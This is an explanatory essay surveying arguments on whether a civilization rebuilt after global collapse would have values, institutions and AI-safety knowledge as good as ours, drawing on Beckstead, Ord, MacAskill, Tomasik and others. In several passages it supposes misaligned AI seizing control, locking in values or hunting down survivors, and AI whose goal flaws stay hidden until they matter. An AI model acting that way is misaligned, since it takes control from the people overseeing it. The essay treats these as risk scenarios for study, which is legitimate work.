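# Whether a Civilization Rebuilt After Collapse Would Be as Well Placed as Ours

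## What is being asked, and why it matters

Researchers who study the worst disasters humanity could face have asked how likely a worldwide collapse of civilization is, and whether the survivors would rebuild. They have paid less attention to whether a rebuilt civilization, with industry and population restored, would be about as likely as ours to reach a good long-term future. The answer affects how much weight a nuclear war or a severe pandemic deserves compared with a disaster that would kill everyone.

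*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026), a post on a forum for people who try to do the most good they can, starts with two countries racing to build AI far beyond human ability. The country that is behind becomes afraid and starts a war, which escalates until a large share of the world's nuclear weapons go off over cities. Soot from the fires blocks sunlight and causes a nuclear winter, in which the planet cools and harvests fail. The world's population quickly falls below one billion. Over some generations, or perhaps some centuries, the survivors might farm, then trade, then build factories, until they have computers again and somebody begins to train large AI systems. They would then be about where the two countries were before the war. The question is whether their chances would be as good as ours.

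### The terms

Collapse means the loss of industrial civilization worldwide, with most people dead but some surviving, though authors draw the line in different places. Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, put a version of the question to the same forum and defined collapse as the death of 90% of the world's population, mainly so that nobody would get stuck on the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set no death toll and define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization. The nuclear war above kills something like seven people in eight, which is borderline under Aldred's definition but clearly a collapse under Sienicki and Sienicki's.

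Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, used a much broader category. In *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a 2015 GiveWell post that later writers still argue with, he distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everyone. Hundreds of millions could be as little as a few per cent of humanity, and a disaster of that size might leave industry standing in most countries. His arguments therefore cover much milder disasters as well as collapse, and may not be equally strong for both.

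Recovery means the return of industrial technology and population after a collapse, whatever values and institutions come with them. Sienicki and Sienicki say that recovery need not recreate present institutions. They also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it can end. A society could still recover after several centuries of poverty, so its failure to rebuild by a given date does not show that it never will.

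An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential for good. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and inescapable dystopia. Some people can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, describes a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as humans conserve giant pandas.

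Ord's book also contains the best-known risk budget, a published list that divides the total probability of existential catastrophe among its causes. According to MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He added that any of his figures could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

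Because AI ranks so far above nuclear war on a list like that, much of the argument about recovery depends on the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed human abilities. One of its dangers is lock-in, when values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Forethought treats the building of AI with general human-level abilities as a key moment of lock-in, partly because control could pass from people to machines, and partly because other decisions, such as the form of a world government or the ownership of resources in space, could become permanent soon afterwards.

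If advanced AI locks in the values people hold when they build it, a later recovery of values may matter very little. Aldred asked respondents to take a very long view. They were to answer "similar values" if values stayed worse for a couple of hundred centuries and then rejoined the path they would have followed anyway. But a civilization that rebuilds in two or three hundred years may reach its AI transition while its values are still worse. David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global disasters, raised this problem in a reply to OscarD. He wrote that temporarily worse values could shape advanced AI, which could then lock them in.

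### Three things that might or might not come back

Aldred split recovery into two steps. The first is the chance that science, technology and the economy return after a collapse, which he took to be close to 1. The second is the chance that, if they return, political systems and moral values recover too. If the first step is nearly certain, the second is the main question. Karim Jebari had made a similar distinction in a 2019 talk. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, says he asked both how likely recovery is and how closely the result would resemble a civilization that had never collapsed. Beckstead was less sure than Aldred that civilization would recover. He guessed only that full recovery was significantly more likely than not, though his idea of full recovery seems to include social as well as technological progress.

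A civilization that regained advanced industry would not necessarily be as well placed as ours, because very different governments have run advanced industrial societies. The Soviet Union had plenty of first-rate science, and GiveWell recounts that it employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A rebuilt industrial world could have one or more governments like that.

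The two steps are not wholly independent, though. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian whom Beckstead consulted, held that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture, willing to question authority and conventional wisdom. If that is right, a society that invented industry from scratch would already have to be fairly open. But survivors of a collapse would have books, ruins and some working machines, and Beckstead distinguishes creating new technology from using and spreading what already exists. A closed and brutal society might manage a good deal of copying, but it is hard to say how far that would take it toward advanced AI.

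Aldred's second step covers both political systems and moral values, and here too one can change without the other. People may still believe in elections while they live under a warlord. One respondent to Aldred thought that differences in how well societies coordinate after a collapse would matter more than differences in what they value. This is at least plausible where the danger is an arms race.

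There is also a third thing, which the two-step split leaves out: the knowledge needed to handle AI safely. By this is meant an understanding of how advanced AI systems go wrong, how to test for it, and how to prevent it. It is technical knowledge, so one might expect it to return with the rest of technology, but the pressure to relearn it is weaker. A chip that fails gets noticed at once, and its builders keep working until it runs. An AI system with a flaw in its goals may perform very well right up to the point where the flaw matters. A society could thus regain the ability to build such systems well before it could check them. Good values would not close the gap either, since a humane and democratic people can still make a fatal engineering mistake. (Present knowledge of AI safety is itself far from complete, so the comparison is with a partial science, and there may be less to lose than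 the phrase suggests.)

Beckstead thought that the risk of creating a misaligned superintelligence would be significantly higher if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it in a violence-prone world, guided by an authoritarian regime. This example combines worse institutions, worse values and less knowledge, so it does not show how much each would add to the risk. A real recovery might restore one of the three without the others.

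### What a risk budget leaves out

In 2015, Beckstead argued against a line of reasoning that he associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some of the people around them. Its first premise is that the moral value of the very long-term future outweighs everything else. Its second is that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, with its long-term prospects relatively unchanged. If both hold, preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more for humanity's ultimate future than preventing a disaster that kills most people. Someone can accept this and still think the deaths terrible, because the claim is about what happens centuries later.

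The second premise also affects how risk is calculated. A risk estimate that counts only extinction and failure to recover leaves out the harm of rebuilding a worse civilization. In such an estimate, a nuclear war after which the survivors rebuild adds nothing to the total, whether the new world is a group of cautious democracies or an empire ruled by one family.

Ord's definition is wider, because it includes a dystopia that nobody can escape. In principle, then, it covers a very bad restart, but it is less clear where one would appear in his list of risks. Suppose that a nuclear war comes in 2040, that rebuilding takes two centuries, and that the new civilization loses control of its AI in 2250 because it built the AI under worse conditions than today's. Ord's list covers a hundred years and sorts catastrophes by cause. The loss of control is an AI catastrophe that falls after those hundred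 years, and a reader could not easily tell whether the nuclear entry includes any of that risk.

Smaller losses fall outside even the wide definition, since an existential catastrophe has to be drastic. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the long-term future is, short of extinction, and it can be modest. In an example from Forethought, governments can remove a 1% chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century by forming a strong world government, but that government would also bring more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Someone who considers only existential risk should agree to it, even though they would give up about 5% of the future's value to save about 1%. A collapse that left the rebuilt civilization permanently 5% worse would be the same sort of loss, and it would not count as an existential risk.

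The size of the omission depends on how likely collapse is compared with extinction. Beckstead believed that for almost every hazard, with AI the possible exception, catastrophes that leave survivors are much more probable than extinction. Even a modest loss per recovery could then add up, and he guessed that the two kinds of event pose roughly comparable total risks to the long-term future. He gave no calculation to support this guess.

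Decisions about AI can also depend on the answer. OscarD mentions the aggressive sabotage of a rival country's AI project. Sabotage could allow more time for safety work, but it could also start the war described at the beginning. Someone who weighs the far future very heavily will worry less about that risk if they expect a rebuilt civilization to do about as well as ours than if they expect a much worse restart.

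### What "better" and "worse" values mean

Writers who worry about worse values after a collapse mostly mean less concern for others, less openness and less democracy. Beckstead's list of what the last few centuries achieved includes democracy, tolerance of religious and ideological difference, the abolition of slavery, civil rights, women's equality, and the lowest levels of violence per person in history. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill predicts that global culture after a catastrophe would be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less morally open-minded, and that democratic government would be less likely in the future. Impartiality here means giving weight to the interests of people outside one's own family or nation. Aldred's examples of good values were democracy, individualism, equality and secularism, and the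 bad example was totalitarianism.

That is a contested moral standard, and two people could agree on every fact about a rebuilt society and still disagree about whether it was better. A devout person need not count the loss of secularism as a decline, and somebody raised to put family or community first may not miss individualism much. GiveWell says openly that it judges progress by broadly utilitarian values, meaning how well things go for everyone affected. Beckstead reports hearing in conversation, and disagreeing with, the view that modern "progress" may have been a change for the worse, given what it has done to the environment, animals, equality and traditional cultures. Someone who accepts that view might welcome a restart that never regained modern habits. Aldred let respondents decide which values to count, and one of them asked whether to answer by a utilitarian ranking or by their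 own.

Openness is more plausible as common ground than the other items. Forethought makes a related point about which values to give AI systems: a system with a somewhat mistaken way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, while one with a somewhat mistaken moral view is more likely to try to preserve that view. The same seems true of societies. A society that tolerates argument can discover that it was wrong about slavery, for example, which a society that punishes argument probably cannot do. This will not persuade people who are already certain that they have the truth, but it gives an openly uncertain person a reason to care more about a rebuilt society's openness than about its particular opinions.

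Being well placed also depends on more than having good values. A rebuilt civilization that knew less about AI might face worse odds than ours even if it shared today's values exactly. It might face better odds despite somewhat harsher values if the memory of the war had made it careful.

Some people think a rebuilt civilization would have roughly the same prospects as ours, because recovery would restore most of what the collapse destroyed. Beckstead and MacAskill expect it to be worse placed. Others think it would be better placed, because it would have the collapse as a warning and more time to mature before the most dangerous technologies arrive. Still others, including OscarD, doubt that anyone can yet say with confidence whether it would be better or worse placed.

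## The view that recovery restores most of what was lost

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the step from 99% to 100% is a very much bigger loss than the step from peace to the 99% war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

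Today, the 99% war would kill about eight billion people and leave about 80 million. Parfit ranks the loss of those last 80 million as worse than the eight billion deaths before it, because the survivors could still have a future. Simon Coghlan explains in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* (2014) that Parfit was mainly thinking of progress in moral philosophy. Parfit believed that religious assumptions had held ethics back, that it might now advance further than science or art, and that extinction would leave the question of right and wrong unanswered forever. Coghlan would add science, art, law and medicine to the work that extinction would leave unfinished.

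The 99% war is therefore the much smaller disaster only if the survivors' descendants take up that work again. If Coghlan is right about Parfit's reasons, the descendants would have to regain more than industry. People who had steel and electricity again, but lived under a church that punished moral argument, would not be making the progress Parfit hoped for.

Whether Parfit is right depends on the relative value of the rebuilt future, r, which is the expected value of the future after a recovery divided by its expected value had there been no collapse. Suppose that recovery is certain, and that the future is so long that the loss from the war's deaths is small by comparison. If the future without a war is worth 100, the loss in going from peace to the 99% war is 100 × (1 − r), and the further loss in going from there to extinction is 100 × r. If r is 0.95, the losses are 5 and 95, and Parfit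 is right by a wide margin. If r is 0.5, the losses are equal. If r is below 0.5, the popular ranking is correct, though probably not for the reason most people have in mind.

Later writers often keep the assumption of recovery but don't discuss r. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, opens with Parfit's two wars and states that recovering from the 99% war would take centuries. Its simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value and treats extinction as the only way to lose that value, so a century in a rebuilt world is worth as much as one in a world that never collapsed.

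Members of the public can also come to accept Parfit's ranking. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* studies how bad people think human extinction would be. According to the British Psychological Society, participants tended to judge extinction far worse than any other outcome only when the researchers made them think past the immediate consequences. In one version of the experiment, more than three-quarters ranked the step to extinction as the greater loss. But thinking about the long term also means imagining what the survivors of the smaller disaster go on to do, and participants who imagine them returning to a life like ours have already assumed that recovery restores most of what was lost.

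### What Bostrom, Ord and Muehlhauser claim

In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined existential risk partly by whether humanity could recover. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover or cope, calling a risk "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if they cannot. An existential risk is both global and terminal: it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide dark age is endurable if it passes, and so is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, because humanity could eventually recover.

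Bostrom's scheme classifies a disaster by whether humanity recovers, but he doesn't estimate how often it would. He allowed that a nuclear war might cause civilization to collapse even if some people survived. He also had separate categories for futures in which a very advanced civilization arises but realizes only a narrow or worthless part of what was possible. These categories can cover bad values, though he doesn't say how likely a collapse would be to lead to them.

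Bostrom's example of the Reich comes closest to a claim about values. Nazi Germany had plenty of factories, so after a Nazi-style Reich humanity would have to recover decent politics. He gives no argument that it would, but the assumption is reasonable if the Reich lasts ten years, since most adults would remember how they had lived before. It is less obvious if the Reich lasts two centuries.

He also wrote that even the worst disasters of the past, including the plague and both world wars, were "mere ripples" that had not determined the long-term fate of the species. That may be true of the wars as they turned out, but Nick Beckstead points out in his GiveWell post that the Second World War might have ended less favorably, with possibly significant consequences for long-term social progress.

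Toby Ord makes a fuller case for material recovery in *The Precipice*. He thinks humanity would probably recover from a collapse eventually. Isolated peoples founded civilizations independently at least seven times. Survivors today would also start with advantages those founders lacked: domesticated plants and animals, metal in the ruins that is easier to use than ore, and tools and written knowledge scattered across the world.

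This is good evidence that cities, writing and machines would return, but much weaker evidence about values. The early civilizations were mostly kingdoms and empires, many of which kept slaves, yet each counts as a success if the test is whether civilization appears. Ord allows for this problem elsewhere, when he discusses inescapable dystopia and "risk factors", such as war between great powers, that make other existential catastrophes more likely. But he doesn't estimate how much better or worse a rebuilt civilization's values would be.

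Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a passage Beckstead quotes that AI may be the most urgent existential risk because it is more likely than other dangers to cause more than a "merely billions dead catastrophe". He wrote that humans are adaptable and already have bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine, so enough people would survive a nuclear war, an engineered virus, a supervolcano or many kinds of asteroid strike to preserve the species, whereas a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. *Extinction of the human species* supports the point about survival, since a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, to cause extinction.

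Muehlhauser's argument is about survival, though. A few thousand people in shelters might be enough to preserve the species, but he doesn't claim in the quoted passage that they would rebuild, let alone that they would rebuild something like the present world.

The gap matters because so many disasters would leave survivors. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who judges futures largely by how much suffering they contain, gives some figures in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). They come from a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median respondent put the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a billion people at 10%, and the chance of one that causes extinction at 1%. That leaves about nine survivable wars for every one that kills everybody. If each survivable war cost more than about a ninth of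 the future's value, the survivable wars would do more expected damage than the extinction. To make them the lesser worry, r would have to average above roughly 0.89. (The survey was informal, and a war with a billion deaths need not cause a collapse. Where industry is still standing in most countries, a value of r close to 1 is much easier to believe.)

### Why values might come back too

The main objection to the view is that its best-known arguments cover only the return of technology, the first of Aldred's two steps, and need a further premise to show that values and institutions would also return. But there is a reasonable three-part case for that premise.

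One reason for this view is that the survivors would still hold today's beliefs, and would have books and laws as well as their own memories. OscarD thinks that if reindustrializing takes tens or hundreds of years, people in places such as Australia and New Zealand would keep moderately strong memories of democracy and some wish to return to it. He expects the belief that slavery is wrong to carry over too, but he also expects values to slip part of the way back towards what has been normal in history.

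This argument gets weaker the longer recovery takes. The survivors' grandchildren would know about elections from people who had voted, but descendants ten generations on would have only books, if anyone had kept copying them. Ideas can survive a long gap in writing. In a rough classification of past civilizations, which OscarD calls weak evidence, most democracies descend culturally from a few ancient ones, especially Greece. That gives some reason to hope democracy can come back, but about two thousand years passed between ancient Athens and modern democracy.

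Another argument relies on competition between societies rather than on memory. Tomasik quotes a review of *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish "extractive" institutions, which let a small group exploit everyone else, from "inclusive" ones, in which many people share in governing. On their account, inclusive institutions encourage innovation and sustain growth. If that is right (later sections examine the evidence), inclusive communities would tend to outgrow the others after a collapse. OscarD infers that it matters less how many surviving communities become democracies than whether the ones that reindustrialize and spread across the world do. One republic among ten warlord states could still lead to a mostly republican world if it reindustrialized first.

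But under the same theory, extractive institutions can produce growth while an economy is far from the technological frontier, as a rebuilding society would be while it copied old technology. A dictatorship might get as far as computers before its institutions began to hold it back, and by then it could be close to building advanced AI. This seems a serious weakness when the theory is applied to collapse, because inclusive societies would have little competitive advantage during rebuilding, when they would need it most.

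Tomasik raises a related doubt, arguing that technology seems more inevitable than democracy because military rivalry forces societies to improve their technology. A state that falls behind in weapons may be conquered, but a state can do very well without elections. He gives present-day China as an example of a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

The last argument is that a society has to cooperate to become advanced. Modern industry depends on huge numbers of strangers trading, training one another and keeping agreements. Tomasik thinks technological progress may largely require relatively peaceful conditions, in which case any advanced civilization would have them and less would be lost in a collapse than it seems. Simon Knutsson suggested a stronger version to him, that survivors who went on to colonize space would probably have had to stop fighting among themselves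 first, so they might be more moral or peaceful than we are.

Tomasik replied that a rebuilding civilization could also stop the fighting through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to its own group. He mentions Sparta, totalitarian states and the mafia as organizations that worked well under ruthless leaders. Advanced technology requires cooperation within a society, which is compatible with great cruelty towards everyone outside it. Such a society might still be worse at science, so it isn't clear how far his reply holds. But the need for cooperation is much stronger evidence against constant civil war than against a competent tyranny.

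Tomasik's view falls between full recovery and lasting loss. He doubts that slavery would have lasted forever if the South had won the American Civil War, and he finds it plausible that the modern world would have been somewhat like ours, though probably somewhat worse. Applied to a collapse, this view would put r below 1, but not drastically, provided that values had time to improve before anyone built an AI that could lock them in.

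### Setting back the clock

In its strongest form, the view is that a collapse only delays civilization. Beckstead, who rejects this version, describes it as the idea that a catastrophe would simply "set back the clock" and civilization would replay itself essentially unchanged. In that case, r is 1, and the delay matters little if the future is long. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that humanity would return to its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years, which is at most one fifty-thousandth of the billion years that Tomasik expects complex life to have left on Earth.

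Some historical evidence suggests that a rebuilt civilization might develop much as ours did. David Christian, a historian who studies very long spans of time, told Beckstead that the world once had four zones with little contact between them (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific), and that they developed along similar lines at different speeds. He thought some very general features of industrialization, such as the eventual use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. He warned that historians are often suspicious of claims like this, and that others might dispute his account of the zones.

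Even if Christian is right, the evidence stops before the period that matters most for values. As Tomasik notes, trade was already well developed by the time industrialization could happen, so there have been no completely independent industrial revolutions. There is therefore no separate history in which to check whether mass democracy or the worldwide abolition of slavery would happen again.

A faithful replay of something like the twentieth century would also bring back its dangers, including another Cold War. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. A world that never collapsed has already survived that period, but a rebuilt one would have to face the same risk again. It would therefore be worse placed unless its people had learned something from the first time, in which case the replay would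 not be exact.

Beckstead's own reply is that we know too little about how civilization develops to be confident that a collapse it survived would not affect its long-term future. He compares us to somebody looking after a sapling that they hope will become a great redwood, who has hardly any experience with saplings and doesn't understand how they grow. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, or went without water for 20% longer than ever before, they could not be confident that its eventual growth would be unaffected, even if they knew it would survive. Economic historians don't agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution, and he guesses that there is even less agreement on whether the social progress of the same centuries was inevitable.

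We have also never seen a modern civilization take a shock of this size. By the estimates Beckstead gives, the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so we cannot infer from it whether such progress would survive a comparable disaster.

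This is a strong reply to anyone who is sure that r is 1. It does much less to show that r is low, because if we don't know how a sapling grows, the damage might be slight or might even help, as pruning sometimes does. Beckstead expects harm because the sapling was growing unusually well before the shock. Someone who doubts that today's values are unusually good can accept his analogy and still expect a rebuilt civilization to do about as well as ours.

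## The view that a rebuilt civilization would be worse placed

Beckstead expects harm from a disaster because he is unsure how civilization develops and thinks the last few centuries were an exception. In his GiveWell post, he says he knows of no other period with comparable social progress. A civilization that lost its progress would probably regain it if progress were normal for human societies. But if progress is rare, a disaster could destroy whatever kept it going, and the survivors might not know what to repair.

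This is a claim about the average restart. Beckstead thinks full recovery is the likelier outcome, but he can consistently expect the rebuilt future to be worth noticeably less, on average, than the one we would have had. Suppose seven recoveries in ten lead to a future just as good, two lead to a future half as good, and one leads to a future worth nothing. Then r is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.8, even though most recoveries lose nothing. A critic would have to show that bad restarts are very rare, or that unexpectedly good ones make up for them.

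### How a disaster could stop progress or turn it

Beckstead first supposes that science keeps advancing only where there are enough scientists with tacit knowledge (skill learned by working beside those who have it), enough talented students to learn from them, innovators who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support the work. Fairly few places are strong in innovative science. If a disaster struck those places hardest, science might stall for decades, or scientific culture might die out and discovery slow to a pre-industrial pace. Joel Mokyr's view makes this more worrying, since he believes that without Europe's scientific culture other countries would never have developed digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

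A stalled world would still have dangerous technology, because people can keep using weapons they could no longer invent. Beckstead imagines a second catastrophe during the stall, or an authoritarian regime that takes root and uses advanced technology to make its power permanent. Disasters seem to come in groups. Colin Rust, a commenter on the post, observed that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. Beckstead calls his stall scenarios very speculative, and some of them describe a failure to rebuild rather than a bad rebuilding. The authoritarian regime matters most here, because it could be in charge when industry returned.

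His worries about social progress begin with culture. Some societies reinforce openness, toleration and equality, but others might reinforce different values just as reliably. As culture becomes more global, it may get easier for one kind of culture to dominate the world, and a bad one could become permanent. Cultures may also have no general tendency to improve, and from some starting points they would only move from one mediocre state to another. In either case, people could settle other planets and still achieve much less than they might have.

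Beckstead adds, citing Steven Pinker's history of violence *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, that social progress may be connected with scientific culture and could be just as fragile. This partly weakens his argument. If openness and science rise and fall together, a society that had lost its openness would struggle to reach advanced AI on its own, so the worst combination, a closed society with very powerful technology, would be rarer. It could still arise where people copied what the old world left behind.

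*Population After a Catastrophe* gives a more definite reason to expect different values. It argues that today's preference for small families would largely survive a disaster, so a world that reindustrialized quickly would level off at a much smaller population, which would be at greater risk of dwindling away. The societies that avoided this would be unusual. Authoritarian government, strict roles for men and women, or civil strife might have stabilized their numbers. But a stronger shared concern for the future could do the same, so the societies that lasted need not be harsh.

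A disaster could also change which governments are strongest. If it hit the open societies hardest, an authoritarian regime might end up with the influence that the United States has today, and Beckstead thinks that such a regime could hold back science and bring on many of the other dangers he lists. This could happen even if people still supported democracy as much as before, because the surviving democracies might have little say in how the world developed.

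War between states could become common again too. Beckstead worries about a world in which the trend toward peace has broken but technology keeps advancing, so that a secret weapons programme like the Soviet one could do far more damage, to a humanity already weakened by the earlier disaster. In a *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Carl Shulman (2020), a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, agreed that present arsenals are very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But if the United States and China gave the military the share of their economies that was usual in the 1950s, and spent half of it on nuclear weapons, he thought each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles, and that warheads could number in the millions after a decade or so. The Cold War peak was a little over 70,000. Shulman was writing about today's economies, but a rebuilt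 world that became as rich as ours could afford the same.

Beckstead's remaining mechanism is the irrevocable mistake. Some technologies may give people only one chance to get a decision right, and he wants the most capable and humane people possible to make it, in a peaceful world. His examples include geoengineering and advanced genetic enhancement, but the main one is a misaligned superintelligence built by less capable scientists in a violent world under an authoritarian regime. He doesn't explain how each condition would cause harm, but presumably less capable scientists would miss flaws, fear of attack would shorten the time for testing, and an engineer who found a problem under a brutal government might keep quiet about it.

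The comparison also depends on how well our own civilization would do. In a 2015 reply to a reader, Beckstead guessed that the world on its current path would be reasonably well prepared for foreseeable extinction-level dangers, and said this made him uneasy about "rocking the boat". He judged that the possible benefits of a disaster, such as serving as a warning, didn't outweigh the harm, but admitted he would find this hard to justify formally. Someone who thinks the present world is already building advanced AI in a reckless hurry could accept all of his mechanisms and still put r close to 1, because the undisturbed future would not be worth much more than the rebuilt one.

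Some scholars of past collapses think history is more informative than Beckstead does. According to its P2P Foundation page, *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection that includes Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", finds that many of the mechanisms and basic challenges facing civilizations have stayed the same throughout history. If so, we can learn something about our own prospects from the fall and recovery of earlier states. That would weaken the argument from lack of precedent, but our prospects could look better or worse as a result.

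### Fewer democracies and a less trusting culture

In his *Better Futures* series, which includes *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill (2025) gives two reasons why a disaster that killed billions of people could do lasting harm even if humanity survived.

One reason is that a collapse might destroy today's democracies, and others might not replace them. MacAskill thinks that today's level of democracy is "fairly contingent", meaning that it could easily have been otherwise, and higher than we should expect if history were run again from an earlier point. If the world became as democratic as it is now in only twenty of a hundred reruns from 1700, a rebuilt world would probably be less democratic than ours. If it did so in ninety-five, destroying today's democracies would probably matter little in the long run. MacAskill gives no number, and even a low one would somewhat overstate the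 loss, because survivors, unlike people in 1700, would remember modern democracy.

The other reason is that MacAskill expects cooperation, trust, impartiality and moral open-mindedness to decline. He gives no evidence for this, but the rest of the series helps explain why he chose those four traits. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe three ways in which humanity might reach a future nearly as good as possible. Most people might come to hold the right moral views and act on them. A minority might do so, and get most of what they want by trading and compromising with everyone else. Or good futures might be so easy to reach that people would arrive at one without aiming for it.

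A less open-minded and impartial culture would be less likely to reach the right moral views, and one with less trust and cooperation would be worse at compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that good futures are hard to reach, but if that is too pessimistic and they are easy to reach, these cultural differences would not matter very much.

The size of the loss also depends on how different failures combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well civilization does on several separate challenges, which might include the treatment of conscious machines and the division of resources in space. They do not apply the model to collapse, but if a more suspicious and narrow-minded civilization handled each of five challenges 10% worse, its future would have only about 59% (0.9⁵) of the value it would otherwise have had. If the value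 were the sum of how well it did on each challenge instead, the same decline would reduce it by only 10%.

Collapses would not happen to a random selection of worlds. MacAskill, crediting Trammell, argues that a world that needs saving from an extinction-level disaster is more likely than others to be uncoordinated and badly run. The same presumably applies to worlds that stumble into nuclear war. Their rebuilt civilizations might do poorly partly because the old ones would have done poorly even without a collapse. Since r compares the same world with and without the collapse, it should include only the damage the collapse adds.

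### From disaster to war to a race for AI

Brian Tomasik reached a similar conclusion in 2013 out of concern about suffering. He fears that a civilization that spread through space could create an enormous amount of it, perhaps in conscious computer programs with no power to object. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he therefore asks how a disaster would affect the chance that countries and factions compromise over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A cautious, cooperative world seems to him more likely to avoid the worst outcomes.

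He expects a disaster to make this harder by disrupting societies, which makes war more likely. War leads governments to take risks to develop technology before their enemies do, and it leaves them too hostile to cooperate. If AGI is within reach, they may then race to build whatever version works. The winner can impose its own aims, and on average everyone gets less of what they want than a bargain would have given them.

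Tomasik's evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which countries developed during or after conflicts. The American project in the Second World War employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India's programme followed its conflict with China, Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India, and Israel's followed its conflicts with its neighbours. These cases are fairly good evidence that war can push governments into crash programmes. But races can also happen in peacetime, and Tomasik mentions the danger of fierce competition between companies, so a war would add to a risk that already exists.

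He suggests that a future shaped by such a race could be worse than a cautious one by 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1000%. Part of this loss might be unavoidable, so he would multiply it by the chance that the outcome depends on what people do, which he puts at more than a third. With a loss of 50% and a chance of one third, the expected loss is about 17%, which must still be multiplied by the chance that the disaster leads to a race.

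The 1000% figure makes sense only because a future full of suffering can be worse than no future at all. The measure r is misleading for somebody who expects even the undisturbed future to contain more bad than good, because a rebuilt future that was twice as bad would have an r of 2, which looks like an improvement. Tomasik's conclusions therefore have to be stated as amounts of suffering, and they can't simply be averaged with Beckstead's.

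Tomasik's chain of events fits some disasters much better than others. If a war or pandemic kills a billion people and leaves laboratories running, the survivors could be racing to build AGI within a few years. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would lack the technology for such a race for generations. Tomasik says that wars usually cause more wars and that the Second World War would not have happened without the First, but those wars were only about twenty years apart. It is much less clear that hostility would last through two centuries of rebuilding.

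Tomasik's argument about a full collapse is simpler. He considers contemporary society remarkably humane by historical standards, and describes a disaster that sets civilization far back as a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. The new conditions could be better than ours, but he thinks they have more room to be worse. He adds that people living in hardship or fear have less energy to care about the suffering of others, especially of beings as strange as conscious software.

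In 2015 he added a note to say that he had become less hopeful that preventing disasters was good by his own standard. Some of them, such as the malicious use of biotechnology, had a significant chance of causing extinction compared with their chance of merely causing chaos and conflict. By a standard that counts only suffering, extinction would at least prevent future suffering in space, so he stopped supporting work against existential risks other than AI. This doesn't undermine his view that survivors of a disaster would be worse at compromise. It changes how much weight that view has when somebody who shares his values decides what to work on. (He had always held that nobody should support a catastrophe, whatever the calculation showed.)

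Tomasik also quotes a blog post in which Shulman guessed that, even if a nuclear war killed the overwhelming majority of people, the risk of never recovering was "on the lower end". Yet Shulman thought that trajectory changes after such a setback, possibly including a weakening of liberal values, "could have a comparable or greater role in long-run impacts" than extinction. These judgments are compatible, because the kind of civilization survivors build matters more if they are likely to rebuild.

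He took the same position in a comment on the GiveWell post, but cautioned that it doesn't settle where extra money would do the most good. He said governments and other institutions give extinction-level dangers little additional attention, so there might be neglected opportunities there. Beckstead replied that the milder disasters were about as neglected in the cases he had looked at.

A war could also redirect the AI transition without causing a worldwide collapse. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a forum post, gives the chance of human extinction from nuclear war as about 1 in 170 billion per year. A commenter on the post, who has also written about lock-in, accepts that direct extinction is the wrong thing to worry about, but argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. The commenter describes a war that ruins Russia, most of the NATO economies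 and their chip supply chains, leaving China dominant just as powerful AGI is about to arrive. This would make it much more likely that one dictator's values become permanent.

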